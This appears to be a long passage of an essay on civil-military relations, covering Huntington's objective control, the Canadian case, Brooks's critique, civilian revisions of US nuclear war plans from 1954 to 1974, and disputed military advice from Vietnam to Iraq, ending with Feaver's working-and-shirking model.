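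Canada is a good test of the theory because its officers took Huntington as their guide and its politicians did not. Two military authors, Horn and Bentley, judged that his book was probably the only work on military professionalism that most Canadian officers knew, though few had read it thoroughly. Kasurak searched military journals and conference papers from 1971 to 2009 for officers' writing on their relations with civilians. He found 23 articles and two other sources, identified their common complaints and followed each through an episode from Canadian history.

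Kasurak tells much of that history in Policy Options (2026). In the 1960s civilians merged the separate services into one force, and in the early 1970s they merged its headquarters with the civilian defence department. Officers complained of "civilianization", and the forces' own surveys found that members had come to see soldiering as just another job. In 1993 soldiers of the Canadian Airborne Regiment tortured and murdered a teenager, Shidane Arone, in Somalia. The forces sought exemption from parts of the Charter of Rights, but they could not show that women or gay members made units less effective. A prolonged sexual-misconduct crisis then led to two judicial inquiries and ended the careers of many generals and admirals.

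Kasurak calls the outcome the triumph of subjective control because civilians repeatedly imposed society's values on the military. He finds that this caused two problems that Huntington would have expected. Officers grew alienated from Canadian society, and they engaged in what the American political scientist Peter Feaver later called shirking, doing what they preferred instead of what civilians asked.

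Kasurak chose these episodes by his own judgement, and they can be read another way. The officers involved had learned from Huntington that civilians had no business in the military's internal affairs, so their resentment may have come from that teaching as much as from what the civilians did. The scandals also weaken the case for autonomy, because the forces were largely policing themselves when the abuses took place.

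Canadian officers have not given up the theory. Their 2024 doctrine, *Fighting Spirit*, lists the matters that belong to the military, including operational planning, internal organisation, career management and discipline. It says the forces should serve society's values only where this does not compromise their military function. Kasurak objects to the doctrine's description of responsibility as "shared". Under Canada's constitution, he says, the prime minister, cabinet and defence minister delegate power to the military and can take it back.

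Some Canadian writers want to keep more of Huntington. McBurnie (2023), in *Bureaucrats With Rifles*, compares the Canadian forces' 2003 statement of values, issued after Somalia, with its 2022 replacement. He concludes that the newer text plays down what war requires and leaves members ill prepared for it, but he analyses documents and does not measure unit performance. Parenteau (2024) seeks to narrow the cultural gap between the forces and society without breaking Huntington's bargain.

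### Brooks on the costs of being apolitical

Huntington's critics in the 1960s said that his unpolitical officer did not exist. Brooks argues that trying to be unpolitical does harm, because officers who learn that professionals are apolitical by definition may assume that whatever they do is apolitical and so stop checking whether it is.

She points to surveys of American officers and veterans. In the late 1990s, 28 percent of veterans who had served at high levels thought that an officer could properly retire or resign in protest if a senior Pentagon civilian asked for something unwise. By 2013 the figure was 63 percent. An officer may see such a resignation as a private act of conscience, but a general who resigns just before a decision and rouses the public makes it politically harder for the president to go ahead. In a survey of more than 4,000 serving army officers, a quarter thought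 it appropriate for serving members to criticise elected officials publicly, and a third wanted no limits on their public political expression. These figures show that the norm is weak, but not that Huntington's teaching weakened it, since officers who want no limits on political speech have plainly rejected that teaching.

Brooks's argument about control is stronger. She separates civilian authority, which means that officers follow orders, from civilian control, which also requires civilians to know what the military is doing and whether it serves their goals. During his first term, President Donald Trump gave commanders wide freedom over raids, air strikes and rules of engagement, and said he was letting the military do its job. In the same years, the command in Afghanistan classified data on the Afghan forces, and in 2019 it stopped assessing how much of the country the Taliban controlled.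 Civilian authority was intact, because an elected president had chosen to delegate. But Congress and the public could no longer follow the war as well, and the president had more difficulty telling whether operations served his aim of reducing the American role. Brooks allows that Trump may have had other reasons for delegating, such as pleasing the troops.

She also argues that Huntington's division of labour makes military advice worse. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained in 2015 that officers learn to start from a clear objective, draw up high-, medium- and low-risk plans and pick the middle one. Elected officials instead ask what options exist and work back to an objective, because they cannot tell what is worth attempting until they know what it would require. An officer who thinks civilians should give him a finished goal will see these questions as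 indecision. Officers may also stop caring whether a war makes sense. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded in Afghanistan, recalled telling his staff that the war was not theirs and that they were technicians working on "the Sam Huntington model".

### What defenders reply

Mackubin Owens, a retired Naval War College professor, points out in the Washington Examiner that Huntington's model leaves policy and grand strategy to civilians and gives officers freedom only in operations and tactics. A president who hands a whole war to officers and does not ask how it is going is therefore neglecting the civilian role.

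Owens also disagrees with Brooks about what Huntington meant by "political". He thinks the word referred to officers who seek power at the expense of other institutions, not to officers who take part in making policy. If Owens is right, Brooks has refuted the version of Huntington's argument that staff colleges taught, but not the book itself. The book does give Brooks some support, because Huntington wanted the military "politically sterile and neutral" and asked officers to keep political considerations out of their professional analysis.

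Owens, also a critic, blames strict objective control, as most officers understand it, for an American military that wins battles without achieving the aims of its wars. But he accepts Huntington's warning that liberal societies try in peacetime to shrink their armed forces or remake them in their own image. He concludes that officers may properly take their case to Congress when they believe a change threatens their profession, though the public can ultimately overrule them.

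Others defend the book as a starting point. Suzanne Nielsen, an American scholar whom Beavis cites, calls it "productive but not perfect" and thinks later work still rests on how Huntington framed the issues. No Left Turns holds that the book's best insights do not depend on the weak parts of its model. Newer theories have not clearly done better, since The Strategy Bridge's *Beyond the Neutral Card* (2023) finds serious flaws in both the older and newer schools.

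These replies defend Huntington's question better than they defend his answer, that autonomy by itself makes officers both obedient and effective. The Canadian record gives that claim little support, and Finer's cases count against it. Huntington has a stronger case that politicians who remake an army for partisan ends will weaken it.

### If officers claimed AI as their own field

Huntington's definitions would put only part of military AI under officers' control. An officer who wanted more could still quote *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession*, in which Huntington (1963) wrote that new technology had made the management of violence "increasingly skilled, complex, and difficult". Deciding how a force should use a targeting program in an operation is management of violence, so it belongs to officers. Building the program does not, because Huntington left technical specialists out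 of the profession. Deciding how many mistaken deaths to accept is policy. A targeting score involves all three. Huntington's rule for mixed questions is that the officer stands aside when the political side appears, which helps only if a commander notices it in time. Applied strictly, his theory gives officers less say over the score than many of his military admirers would expect.

Janowitz would accept officers who understand software as members of the profession. He would expect them to argue for the systems they favour and would want their schooling to cover the political effects of those systems. He would not treat AI as an exclusively military matter, because he thought technology was bringing military and civilian work closer together.

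Finer would worry about officers claiming that only soldiers are competent to judge AI. He listed such claims among the motives for military intervention in politics, and he expected them to cause conflict over budgets, industry and foreign policy, all of which AI affects. He would want to know whether the officers still accepted that civilians could overrule them.

Under a communist system of subjective control, the party would choose reliable people to run the software and check its output for loyalty. A democratic government could do a milder version of this by promoting officers for their political views, or buying models because their output fits its politics. Huntington's warning about subjective control applies to that as well.

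Brooks draws on the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who showed that professions compete for control over kinds of work. On that view, a general who claims authority over AI is partly competing for it, chiefly with the companies and civilian scientists who build it. Simon Stuart, then chief of the Australian Army, said in 2024 that the army profession rests on jurisdiction, expertise and self-regulation, drawing partly on Huntington. The general's claim can be tested against these three criteria. A government can grant jurisdiction over military uses of AI, and an army can build expertise by training officers to test and use a model. Self-regulation is harder, because an army can discipline an officer who misuses the model but cannot discipline the company engineers who trained it.

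## Who wrote the nuclear war plans, 1954 to 1974

Huntington based officers' authority on expertise gained through long study and practice, but nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. American officers had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none. Alain Enthoven, a young economist who moved from the RAND Corporation to the Pentagon, reportedly told an air force general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had.

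RAND, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the air force, employed most of the civilians who became authorities on nuclear strategy. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist who had written about sea power, argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars. Albert Wohlstetter had trained in mathematical logic. Herman Kahn, a physicist, became famous for calculating how a country might survive a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed war as a form of bargaining, and William Kaufmann, another political scientist, looked for ways to keep a nuclear war limited. They formed a close circle, and in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked more than thirty RAND colleagues for criticism, including Brodie, Schelling, Kaufmann and Enthoven.

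An air force officer knew far better than an economist how to get a bomber through enemy defences. But the choice of where to keep the bombers affected the need for tankers, fuel and radar, and the analysts had the time and the mathematics to include all of these in one comparison. They belonged to no command, so their careers did not depend on the answer. RAND (1996) credits its early successes to access to all levels of the air force and freedom to set its own research goals, both of which the air force had granted.

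### The study of bomber bases

The most famous of these analyses began in 1951, when the air force's headquarters staff asked RAND for advice. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from a planned force of about 1,600 B-47s, jet bombers that could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Bases in the United States were at least 3,300 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland, so the air force planned to move nearly all its B-47s overseas as soon as a war began.

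The team compared four ways of basing the bombers. They could fight from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union or from overseas bases further away. They could also fly from bases at home and refuel on the way, either from tanker aircraft or by landing briefly at overseas airfields.

Relying on tankers tripled the cost of a B-47 system at a range of 3,600 miles and multiplied it by ten at 5,200 miles, because longer flights required more tankers. A refuelling airfield added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers. For a campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the tanker system cost 3.2 times as much as the system with refuelling stops.

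The team then estimated how many bombers the Soviet Union could destroy on the ground. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, and crews there would have too little warning to get away. Crews in the United States had a better chance if radar covered their bases. A surprise attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers there, but adequate warning would cut the loss to less than 20 percent.

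Finally, the team varied the strength of the Soviet attack on the bases. If the Soviets used 30 bombs, the forward bases did better than tankers but worse than refuelling stops. If they used 120, the forward bases cost as much as the tankers. The bases further back did worst, because they required long flights and were still exposed to atomic attack. The cost of the system with refuelling stops hardly changed, since a bomber would spend only two or three hours at an airfield near enemy territory.

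The team therefore recommended keeping the bombers at home, flying them off their bases on warning and using overseas airfields only for refuelling. It admitted that it had no reliable knowledge of Soviet strength in 1956, but refuelling stops came out best whether the Soviet attack was weak or strong, which makes the recommendation more convincing.

Officers were partly aware of the problem, and the air force had already adopted refuelling stops for some of its medium bombers. RAND's follow-up report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), was more critical of the military. It found that official war games, including some at the highest levels, had shown American bombers surviving a surprise attack because the designers assumed there would be warning, although a sensible enemy would fly under or around the radar. RAND proposed about fifty measures and put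 their cost at 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

One weakness of the method was that its results could go out of date quickly. In the same year as the base study, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against ballistic missiles that arrived without warning. The analysis also covered only what bases did for the bombers. When a General Smith publicly defended overseas bases, Wohlstetter answered in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that he too thought them indispensable and had examined only one of their functions. An ally hosting a base might have cared more about its other functions.

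### The first joint war plan

RAND's analysts could advise on where to keep the bombers, but officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew them, chose most of the targets. A 1956 SAC study listed 1,200 cities and 1,100 airfields, according to HeraldNet's *How U.S. planned to nuke Soviet Union, China during Cold War*. By 1960 other commanders were planning to strike about half of all scheduled targets, and often wanted the same ones. That August the Joint Chiefs ordered a single plan and put SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, in charge of writing it.

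Eisenhower had decided in February that the plan should attack a mixture of military targets and cities, with at least a 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to each aim point. A staff from all the services, most of them SAC officers, finished it in about four months at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. They called it the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President John F. Kennedy, describes how the planners cut more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations. Many were close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. The forces on constant alert could launch 1,685 weapons at once. With at least fourteen hours to prepare, the United States could launch 3,267. The plan had fourteen options, but these differed mainly in how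 much time the forces had to prepare.

The required chance of delivery increased the number of weapons needed. If each bomber or missile has an even chance of getting through, two give a 75 percent chance that at least one arrives, and three give 87.5 percent. The planners' average was about 85 percent, well above Eisenhower's minimum, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The planners also judged damage by blast alone, and the army and navy complained that including fire and radiation would have reduced the number of weapons required.

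In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that carrying out the plan with the full force would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people and 104 million people in China, according to a declassified document described in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). They estimated that it would also kill some 2.6 million people in Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defences. Yet even if the United States struck first, they expected it to severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet forces able to attack it.

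### Kistiakowsky's inspection

Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha in November 1960 to examine the planners' methods. George Rathjens, who went with him, recalled in a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the navy had prompted the visit because it feared the air force would use the plan to strengthen its own position.

The planners stressed that their procedure was objective. They gave each target points for its military worth and used computers to match weapons to targets. The *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reported that so many steps depended on judgement that the points and the calculations were "of very secondary importance". The staff computed two important parts of the plan by machine and then redid them by judgement. Kistiakowsky warned that if the planners applied the same methods to a smaller force, they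 might produce "evidence" that the country needed more weapons.

He still advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect. He wrote that it followed the president's instructions and was the best anyone could expect under the circumstances. The plan came into force in April 1961, three months after Kennedy took office.

That September *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum by the economist Carl Kaysen of Kennedy's White House staff, suggested replacing the opening attack with a small surprise strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. Such a strike might have killed far fewer people, but a president could also have found it easier to order.

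The Joint Chiefs replied to such ideas in their briefing a week later. They told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole", because the first attacks would clear a path through Soviet defences for the later ones, and that weapons held back might not survive. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many were so close to cities that the Soviets might not notice any restraint, and fallout would kill many millions anyway. These were serious arguments, given the weapons of 1961. But the planners had themselves chosen to aim so many weapons at so many places, which made a limited attack harder to recognise.

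### McNamara's options

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted the president to have choices in a nuclear war. In May 1961 his office sent commanders a paper, drafted by the analyst Daniel Ellsberg, that asked for ways to spare cities and keep some weapons in reserve. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, thought the existing instructions were good enough. In July he told the Joint Chiefs that he could start on the next plan under those instructions if new guidance did not arrive by 1 August.

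The outsiders now lost some of their best tool, the ability to test military plans. In August the navy circulated the results of its own war game of SIOP-62, which civilian organisations had helped to run. Power complained that these organisations might have compromised the plan's secrecy. He stopped his own staff's manual games and had the material destroyed. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans. Protecting the plan was a legitimate aim, but the ban left fewer people able to find the plan's faults.

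New guidance reached Omaha on 30 October. SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, offered five kinds of attack.

| Option | Circumstances | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States strikes first, expecting an attack | Nuclear forces |
| 2 | The United States strikes first, expecting an attack | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities |
| 3 | Warning that an attack is under way | Nuclear forces |
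| 4 | Warning that an attack is under way | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities |
| 5 | Warning that an attack is under way | All of these, and targets in cities |

Pentagon officials and RAND consultants reasoned that if the United States limited itself to smaller attacks that spared Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would have a reason to spare American ones. McNamara presented the idea to the NATO allies in Athens in 1962.

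But the options did not make the plan much smaller. The guidance called for a 90 percent expectation of severe damage at bomber bases and known missile sites, and wherever the options competed for forces, planners had to favour option 5. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that anyone would ever use option 3, so planners assigned weapons to it last. American commands committed 3,419 weapons to the new plan, more than to the old one. Planners still aimed about 80 weapons at the Moscow area, according to Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). McNamara accepted the plan and praised Power's staff.

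Choosing between attacks also required working communications. Vice Admiral E. H. Parker, who had been Power's deputy on the planning staff, doubted that communications would survive a nuclear attack. He preferred to trust the operational commander to do his best with what he had.

### Authority in advance, and locks

Eisenhower had already secretly authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, a practice called predelegation. In the mid-1950s he did this for air defence over American territory. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions, which let senior commanders respond if the Soviet Union launched missiles at the United States and nobody could reach the president. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gave the public its first documentary proof of this.

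The instructions limited how commanders could use nuclear weapons. A 1957 draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, restricted them to the size and number of weapons they needed against military targets and required them to report any use to the president at once. The Joint Chiefs' orders to the Atlantic commander, published by the Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, included a procedure for confirming that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened and told him to warn bomber crews that he might recall them.

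Both sides had reason to fear an attack on their leaders. Bruce Blair, a nuclear missile launch officer in the 1970s and later a critic of American nuclear policy, wrote that secret American studies had found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's political and military leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders (Blair 2014). Without predelegation, an enemy who destroyed Washington might have escaped retaliation.

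Kennedy worried more about a launch that no president had ordered. In June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which called for permissive action links on American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. These electronic locks stop a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They replaced part of the physical barrier lost when civilians gave up custody of the bombs.

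Feaver (1992), in *Guarding the Guardians*, called the problem behind both measures the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and must never be used without such an order. Predelegation lets a commander act without hearing from Washington, but it increases the number of people who might act wrongly. Locks make unauthorized use harder, but a lost code or a broken link could leave a weapon useless in a war. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons more tightly than any others. A president who wanted both measures had to decide whether commanders with advance authority should also hold the codes.

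Officers worried that a lock might block a valid order. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that SAC avoided this risk on its Minuteman missiles by setting the code to eight zeros, which every launch crew knew. McNamara told Blair he had believed in the 1960s that locks were protecting the missiles. When Blair told him about the code, McNamara asked who had authorized it.

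The air force denies this, and stated in a document prepared for Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair replied that until 1977 the missiles would not accept a launch command unless the panel showed eight zeros, and that the crews' checklists included making sure it did. His account of what crews did is hard to dismiss, because he had done the job himself and the air force was defending its own conduct. He is a weaker witness on SAC's motives, because he joined the crews after SAC would have chosen the code. If he is right, McNamara left office thinking he had solved a problem that SAC had quietly brought back.

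### From Nixon to Schlesinger

Later presidents inherited much the same plan. A week after taking office in January 1969, Richard Nixon went to the Pentagon with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, for a briefing on the war plan. By 1971 each of its five options required between 3,200 and 4,200 weapons, according to *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005). Kissinger thought that no enemy would believe a threat on that scale in a regional crisis.

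He could not easily get an alternative, or even a full account of the plan. The Joint Chiefs reported that the plan was sound and that changes would weaken it. After Kissinger visited SAC's headquarters in 1970, its commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported that his staff had deliberately not gone into certain aspects of the plan. SAC was preserving an information asymmetry, a gap in knowledge that let it judge what the president's own adviser could not. There was a practical obstacle too, as a Pentagon study found that the main command centres could not both survive an attack and direct a limited nuclear war.

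Change came from inside the Pentagon in 1972, when the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked John Foster, the department's civilian head of research, to lead a review of nuclear targeting. A wider review by several agencies followed in 1973. According to its report, published by the Office of the Historian as *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, the public thought that American weapons threatened Soviet people and industry, but the plans put most of the effort into attacking military forces. Official statements did not identify the targets. Presidents had asked several times for flexible options, but planners had no national policy on how to create them. The smallest attack in recent versions of the plan would have used 2,500 warheads.

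The report proposed to keep the massive attacks and add smaller ones. Planners would prepare some of these in advance and work out others during a crisis to suit the president's aims. Nixon approved the policy on 17 January 1974. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary and a former RAND analyst, had already made it public. In his March report to Congress, he wrote that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, 2006).

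Schlesinger's detailed guidance followed in April. It was specific about large attacks but described limited ones only in general terms. The new war plan took effect in 1976, but President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, was still reporting that the Pentagon had not effectively carried out some of the actions Nixon had ordered, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*.

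### Correction or false precision

In these twenty years, the president's men often sided with one group of officers against another, much as they had in 1948. The army and navy had criticised SIOP-62 on many of the same grounds as Kistiakowsky, but they could not order a change. The civilians' main contribution was the authority to do so. The plan's authors may have had little reason to change a dangerous plan themselves. Admiral Roy Johnson, who was Power's deputy from 1962, said in 1980 that SAC's people never seemed satisfied "that to kill once was enough", and that planning for overkill had justified more forces and a larger budget.

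On the other reading, the civilians replaced SAC's false precision with their own. The bomber-base team could vary the number of Soviet bombs and check whether its conclusion changed. Nobody could do the same for controlled nuclear war, because its course depended on how leaders in Moscow would interpret an American attack when they were frightened. The 1973 report openly stated its key assumption, that there were limits to the losses each side would accept. General John Meyer, then SAC's commander, doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. The State Department's planning staff warned of overconfidence, and Kissinger wrote on its paper that it was good but that he disagreed with much of it. In August 1974, seven months after Nixon signed the order, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was less likely to adopt limited strikes in an exchange between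 the two homelands than in a regional war.

The policy has nevertheless lasted. Its directions "remain at the heart of U.S. thinking today", according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). The case for civilians correcting military planners is strong on the bombers' exposure and the size of SIOP-62, where the analysts had figures to check. But Meyer and Schlesinger were both guessing about whether a nuclear war would stay limited once it had begun.

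## Disputed military advice from Vietnam to Afghanistan, 1964 to 2011

Historians can compare what officers told American presidents about Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan with what happened, which is impossible for advice on fighting a limited nuclear war because no such war has been fought. In the three wars, officers were right in some cases and wrong in others, and they disagreed with one another in every case.

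### The Joint Chiefs and Johnson, 1964 to 1965

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson wanted to save South Vietnam from the communists without a large war that might lose him that year's election or, later, his social programmes. McNamara, still defence secretary, offered "graduated pressure", in which the United States would increase its bombing and troop numbers step by step until North Vietnam stopped supporting the insurgency in the South. Several of the Joint Chiefs thought this too weak and wanted to strike much harder at the start.

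H. R. McMaster, an army officer and historian, wrote the best-known account of what followed, *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). He argued that Johnson and McNamara kept the Joint Chiefs at a distance and misled Congress and the public about how large the commitment was becoming. He also blamed the chiefs, who doubted that the policy would work but did not confront the president. They accepted each small step, hoping he would later have to approve the bigger war they wanted.

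Rivalry between the services made this easier for Johnson. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, draws on McMaster to show how widely they disagreed. The air force wanted to break North Vietnam's will by bombing. The army wanted a large ground force in the South, with little or no bombing of the North and little or no role for the Marines. The navy thought the whole war was a distraction. When the Joint Chiefs recommended sending 90,000 more troops, the head of the Marine Corps offered a plan that needed only 5,000 marines, and Johnson accepted it.

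But Johnson did hear some blunt advice. According to notes of a White House meeting on 22 July 1965, the same Marine commandant, General Wallace Greene, told him that the war would take five years and 500,000 troops. Six days later Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 troops to 125,000 and said he would send more if commanders needed them. By 1968 more than 500,000 Americans were in Vietnam. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, which North Vietnam won in 1975.

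Other historians assign blame for the failure in Vietnam differently. Robert Buzzanco argued in *Masters of War* (1996) that senior officers understood the dangers and framed their requests so that civilians would be blamed if the war failed. Fredrik Logevall argued in *Choosing War* (1999) that Johnson rejected chances to negotiate, partly to protect his own credibility. If Logevall is right, franker advice from the Joint Chiefs might have changed little, especially since most of them wanted more force.

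Readers also dispute the lesson of McMaster's book. Many officers took it to mean that the Joint Chiefs should have blocked the policy or resigned. Richard Kohn, the historian who supervised McMaster's doctorate, replied in 2002 that it meant much less, only that the chiefs owed their superiors frank advice and owed Congress honest answers when it asked.

### Cohen's unequal dialogue

It became "an article of faith" in the military that civilian meddling lost the Vietnam War, according to *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003). Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, disputed this in his book *Supreme Command* (2002). Johnson and McNamara did pick bombing targets in North Vietnam, he wrote in an article based on the book, *Supreme Command in the 21st Century* (Cohen, 2002), but they never questioned the assumptions behind "search and destroy", the army's method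 of wearing the enemy down by hunting its units. He added that they left General William Westmoreland in command for four years, whereas Abraham Lincoln could decide within months that a general was incapable.

Cohen was attacking what he called the "normal theory", a popular version of Huntington's objective control. In this theory, politicians set the goals, choose a commander, and step in again only to replace him if he fails. Cohen studied Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, and found that none worked this way. They questioned and harassed their generals throughout their wars but seldom overruled them. They welcomed blunt disagreement in private and demanded obedience once they had decided. Cohen called this an unequal dialogue, because both sides speak freely but the civilian keeps the final authority.

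Cohen gave three reasons for political leaders to question their officers. First, small military details can have large political consequences. Churchill had to consider whether to raise the speed of Atlantic convoys by two knots, which would make the ships in the faster convoys safer but leave more ships out of them. Second, officers disagree on professional questions. Clemenceau had to choose between the defensive doctrines of his two senior generals, Ferdinand Foch and Philippe Pétain. Third, the officers who rise in peacetime may be unfit for war, and a politician can judge them only by questioning them closely. Cohen thought that failing to question officers was dangerous outside the United States too. He blamed Israel's disaster of 1973 partly on political leaders who had accepted their officers' reckless assumptions about the Arab armies.

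One objection to Cohen's approach is that it licenses amateurs to meddle. The political scientist Michael Desch called it intrusive and bound to cause friction, and he wanted a return to separate spheres for officers and civilians. Cohen's answer, as Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command* explains it, is that a politician who tries to dictate military action is nearly always foolish, but that no military subject should be closed to civilian questions, and that when to intervene is a matter of prudence. This is sensible advice for a leader like Churchill, but an arrogant minister will also think himself prudent. Cohen's choice of cases also helps his argument, since all four leaders won their wars and had the political strength to overrule or dismiss a general.

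### Shinseki's estimate and the invasion of Iraq, 2003

On 25 February 2003, three weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki how many troops the occupation would need. Shinseki, the army's chief of staff and a former commander of the peacekeeping force in Bosnia, answered, "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told another congressional committee that this figure was "wildly off the mark". He said he found it hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war, and that Iraq, unlike Bosnia, had no record of fighting between ethnic militias.

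President George W. Bush, his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and General Tommy Franks, the commander for the region, decided how many troops would invade Iraq. Military planners at first wanted a long build-up and a large army, as in the 1991 Gulf War. Rumsfeld pressed Franks for a ground force about two-fifths the size of the one used in 1991. Some of his reasons were political, and Cohen would have thought them proper for a civilian to raise. The president had not formally decided on war, and a huge deployment would be hard to reverse. It would also strain Kuwait, the one country from which a ground invasion could start. A smaller and faster force might surprise Saddam Hussein before he could wreck the oil fields.

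Baghdad fell in about three weeks. Looting followed, then an insurgency the Americans had not prepared for. By late 2007 the United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq, more than when it took the capital, so Wolfowitz's main argument had failed.

Cohen wrote in an afterword to the 2003 paperback of his book that the war plan had followed his model and that Rumsfeld had "won his war". But two years later he admitted that he had never imagined the high command would treat the period after combat as secondary.

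Desch blamed the result on civilians' wilful disregard of military advice, and the charge is partly fair. But *Dereliction of Duty Redux* (2007), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, points out that the officers' own planning for the occupation was poor. American forces had no doctrine for it and did not stop the looting. The Joint Chiefs would probably have sent more troops, but there is no evidence that they would have used them to prevent an insurgency. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the time, also rejected Desch's account. He and Kohn argued in *Salute and Disobey?* (Myers, Kohn and colleagues, 2007) that it contained errors of fact and interpretation.

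Rumsfeld had questioned his officers hard about the size and speed of the invasion, but hardly anyone questioned him or Franks about what would happen afterwards. A writer for the History News Network complains that Bush left the most important details to the two of them. Cohen's model makes the head of government responsible for asking the final questions, which Bush did not do.

Shinseki retired that June at the end of his normal term, but many officers believed that Rumsfeld had punished him for speaking out, which probably affected what others were willing to say. At least three serving generals reportedly declined to succeed Shinseki before a retired general accepted, according to Government Executive's *Stakes high in battle between Rumsfeld, generals* (2006).

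### Feaver on working and shirking

*Armed Servants* (2003), by Peter Feaver, the political scientist who had described the "always/never" dilemma of nuclear weapons, focuses on officers' expectations of punishment. Huntington relied on officers' sense of themselves as professionals, while Feaver used principal-agent theory, the study of how someone who delegates a task (the principal) gets the person doing it (the agent) to act as wished. Elected civilians have this problem with officers, as employers do with employees.

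Feaver says officers are "working" when they try their best to do what civilians want, and "shirking" when they pursue their own preferences instead, however hard they work at it. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's ideas suit African states, compares the problem to taking a car to a mechanic. The owner cannot tell what is wrong with the car, and the mechanic earns more from an expensive repair. Similarly, officers who dislike a mission can exaggerate its cost, and those who want a larger budget can exaggerate a threat. Delay and leaks to the press also count as shirking.

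Civilians can respond by watching officers more closely. The mildest method is to promise the military more freedom if it complies, and to choose its leaders carefully. They can also rely on "fire alarms", Feaver's term for reporters, think tanks or rival services that have their own reasons to expose a problem. "Police patrols", which include audits, compulsory reports and public hearings, are more intrusive. Civilians can also write rules of engagement themselves or take back authority they have delegated.

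Civilian monitoring of the military has little effect unless punishment may follow. Civilians can cut budgets, force an officer to retire (sometimes at a lower rank), prosecute him, rebuke him publicly or stop inviting him to meetings. Most work on principals and agents assumes that an employer who catches a shirker will punish him. Feaver did not assume this about the military, because a popular general may be politically stronger than the president who wants to dismiss him.

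A simple condition captures the officer's side of this. He shirks when

gain from shirking > chance of detection × chance of punishment × cost of punishment.

Suppose an officer would gain 2 units by quietly delaying an order he dislikes. He thinks there is a 0.5 chance that civilians will notice and, if they do, a 0.5 chance that they will punish him, in which case he would lose 10 units. His expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 units, which is more than he would gain, so he complies. If the chance of detection fell below 0.4, his expected loss would fall below 2 and he would delay the order. AI could raise the chance of detection by recording officers' decisions, or lower it by making the reasons for them harder to see.

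Closer monitoring does not help if officers don't expect punishment. If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of punishment is 0.2, the expected penalty is only 1.6, and the officer shirks even though civilians will probably catch him. Feaver explained the 1990s in roughly this way. During the Cold War, officers had obeyed civilians they disagreed with, partly because President Truman, who was unpopular, had dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a national hero, in 1951. Under President Bill Clinton, civilians watched officers closely, but officers did not expect him to punish them. Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the military, and General Colin Powell, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs when Clinton took office, was very popular. Powell worked with a senator to weaken Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and he kept his post.

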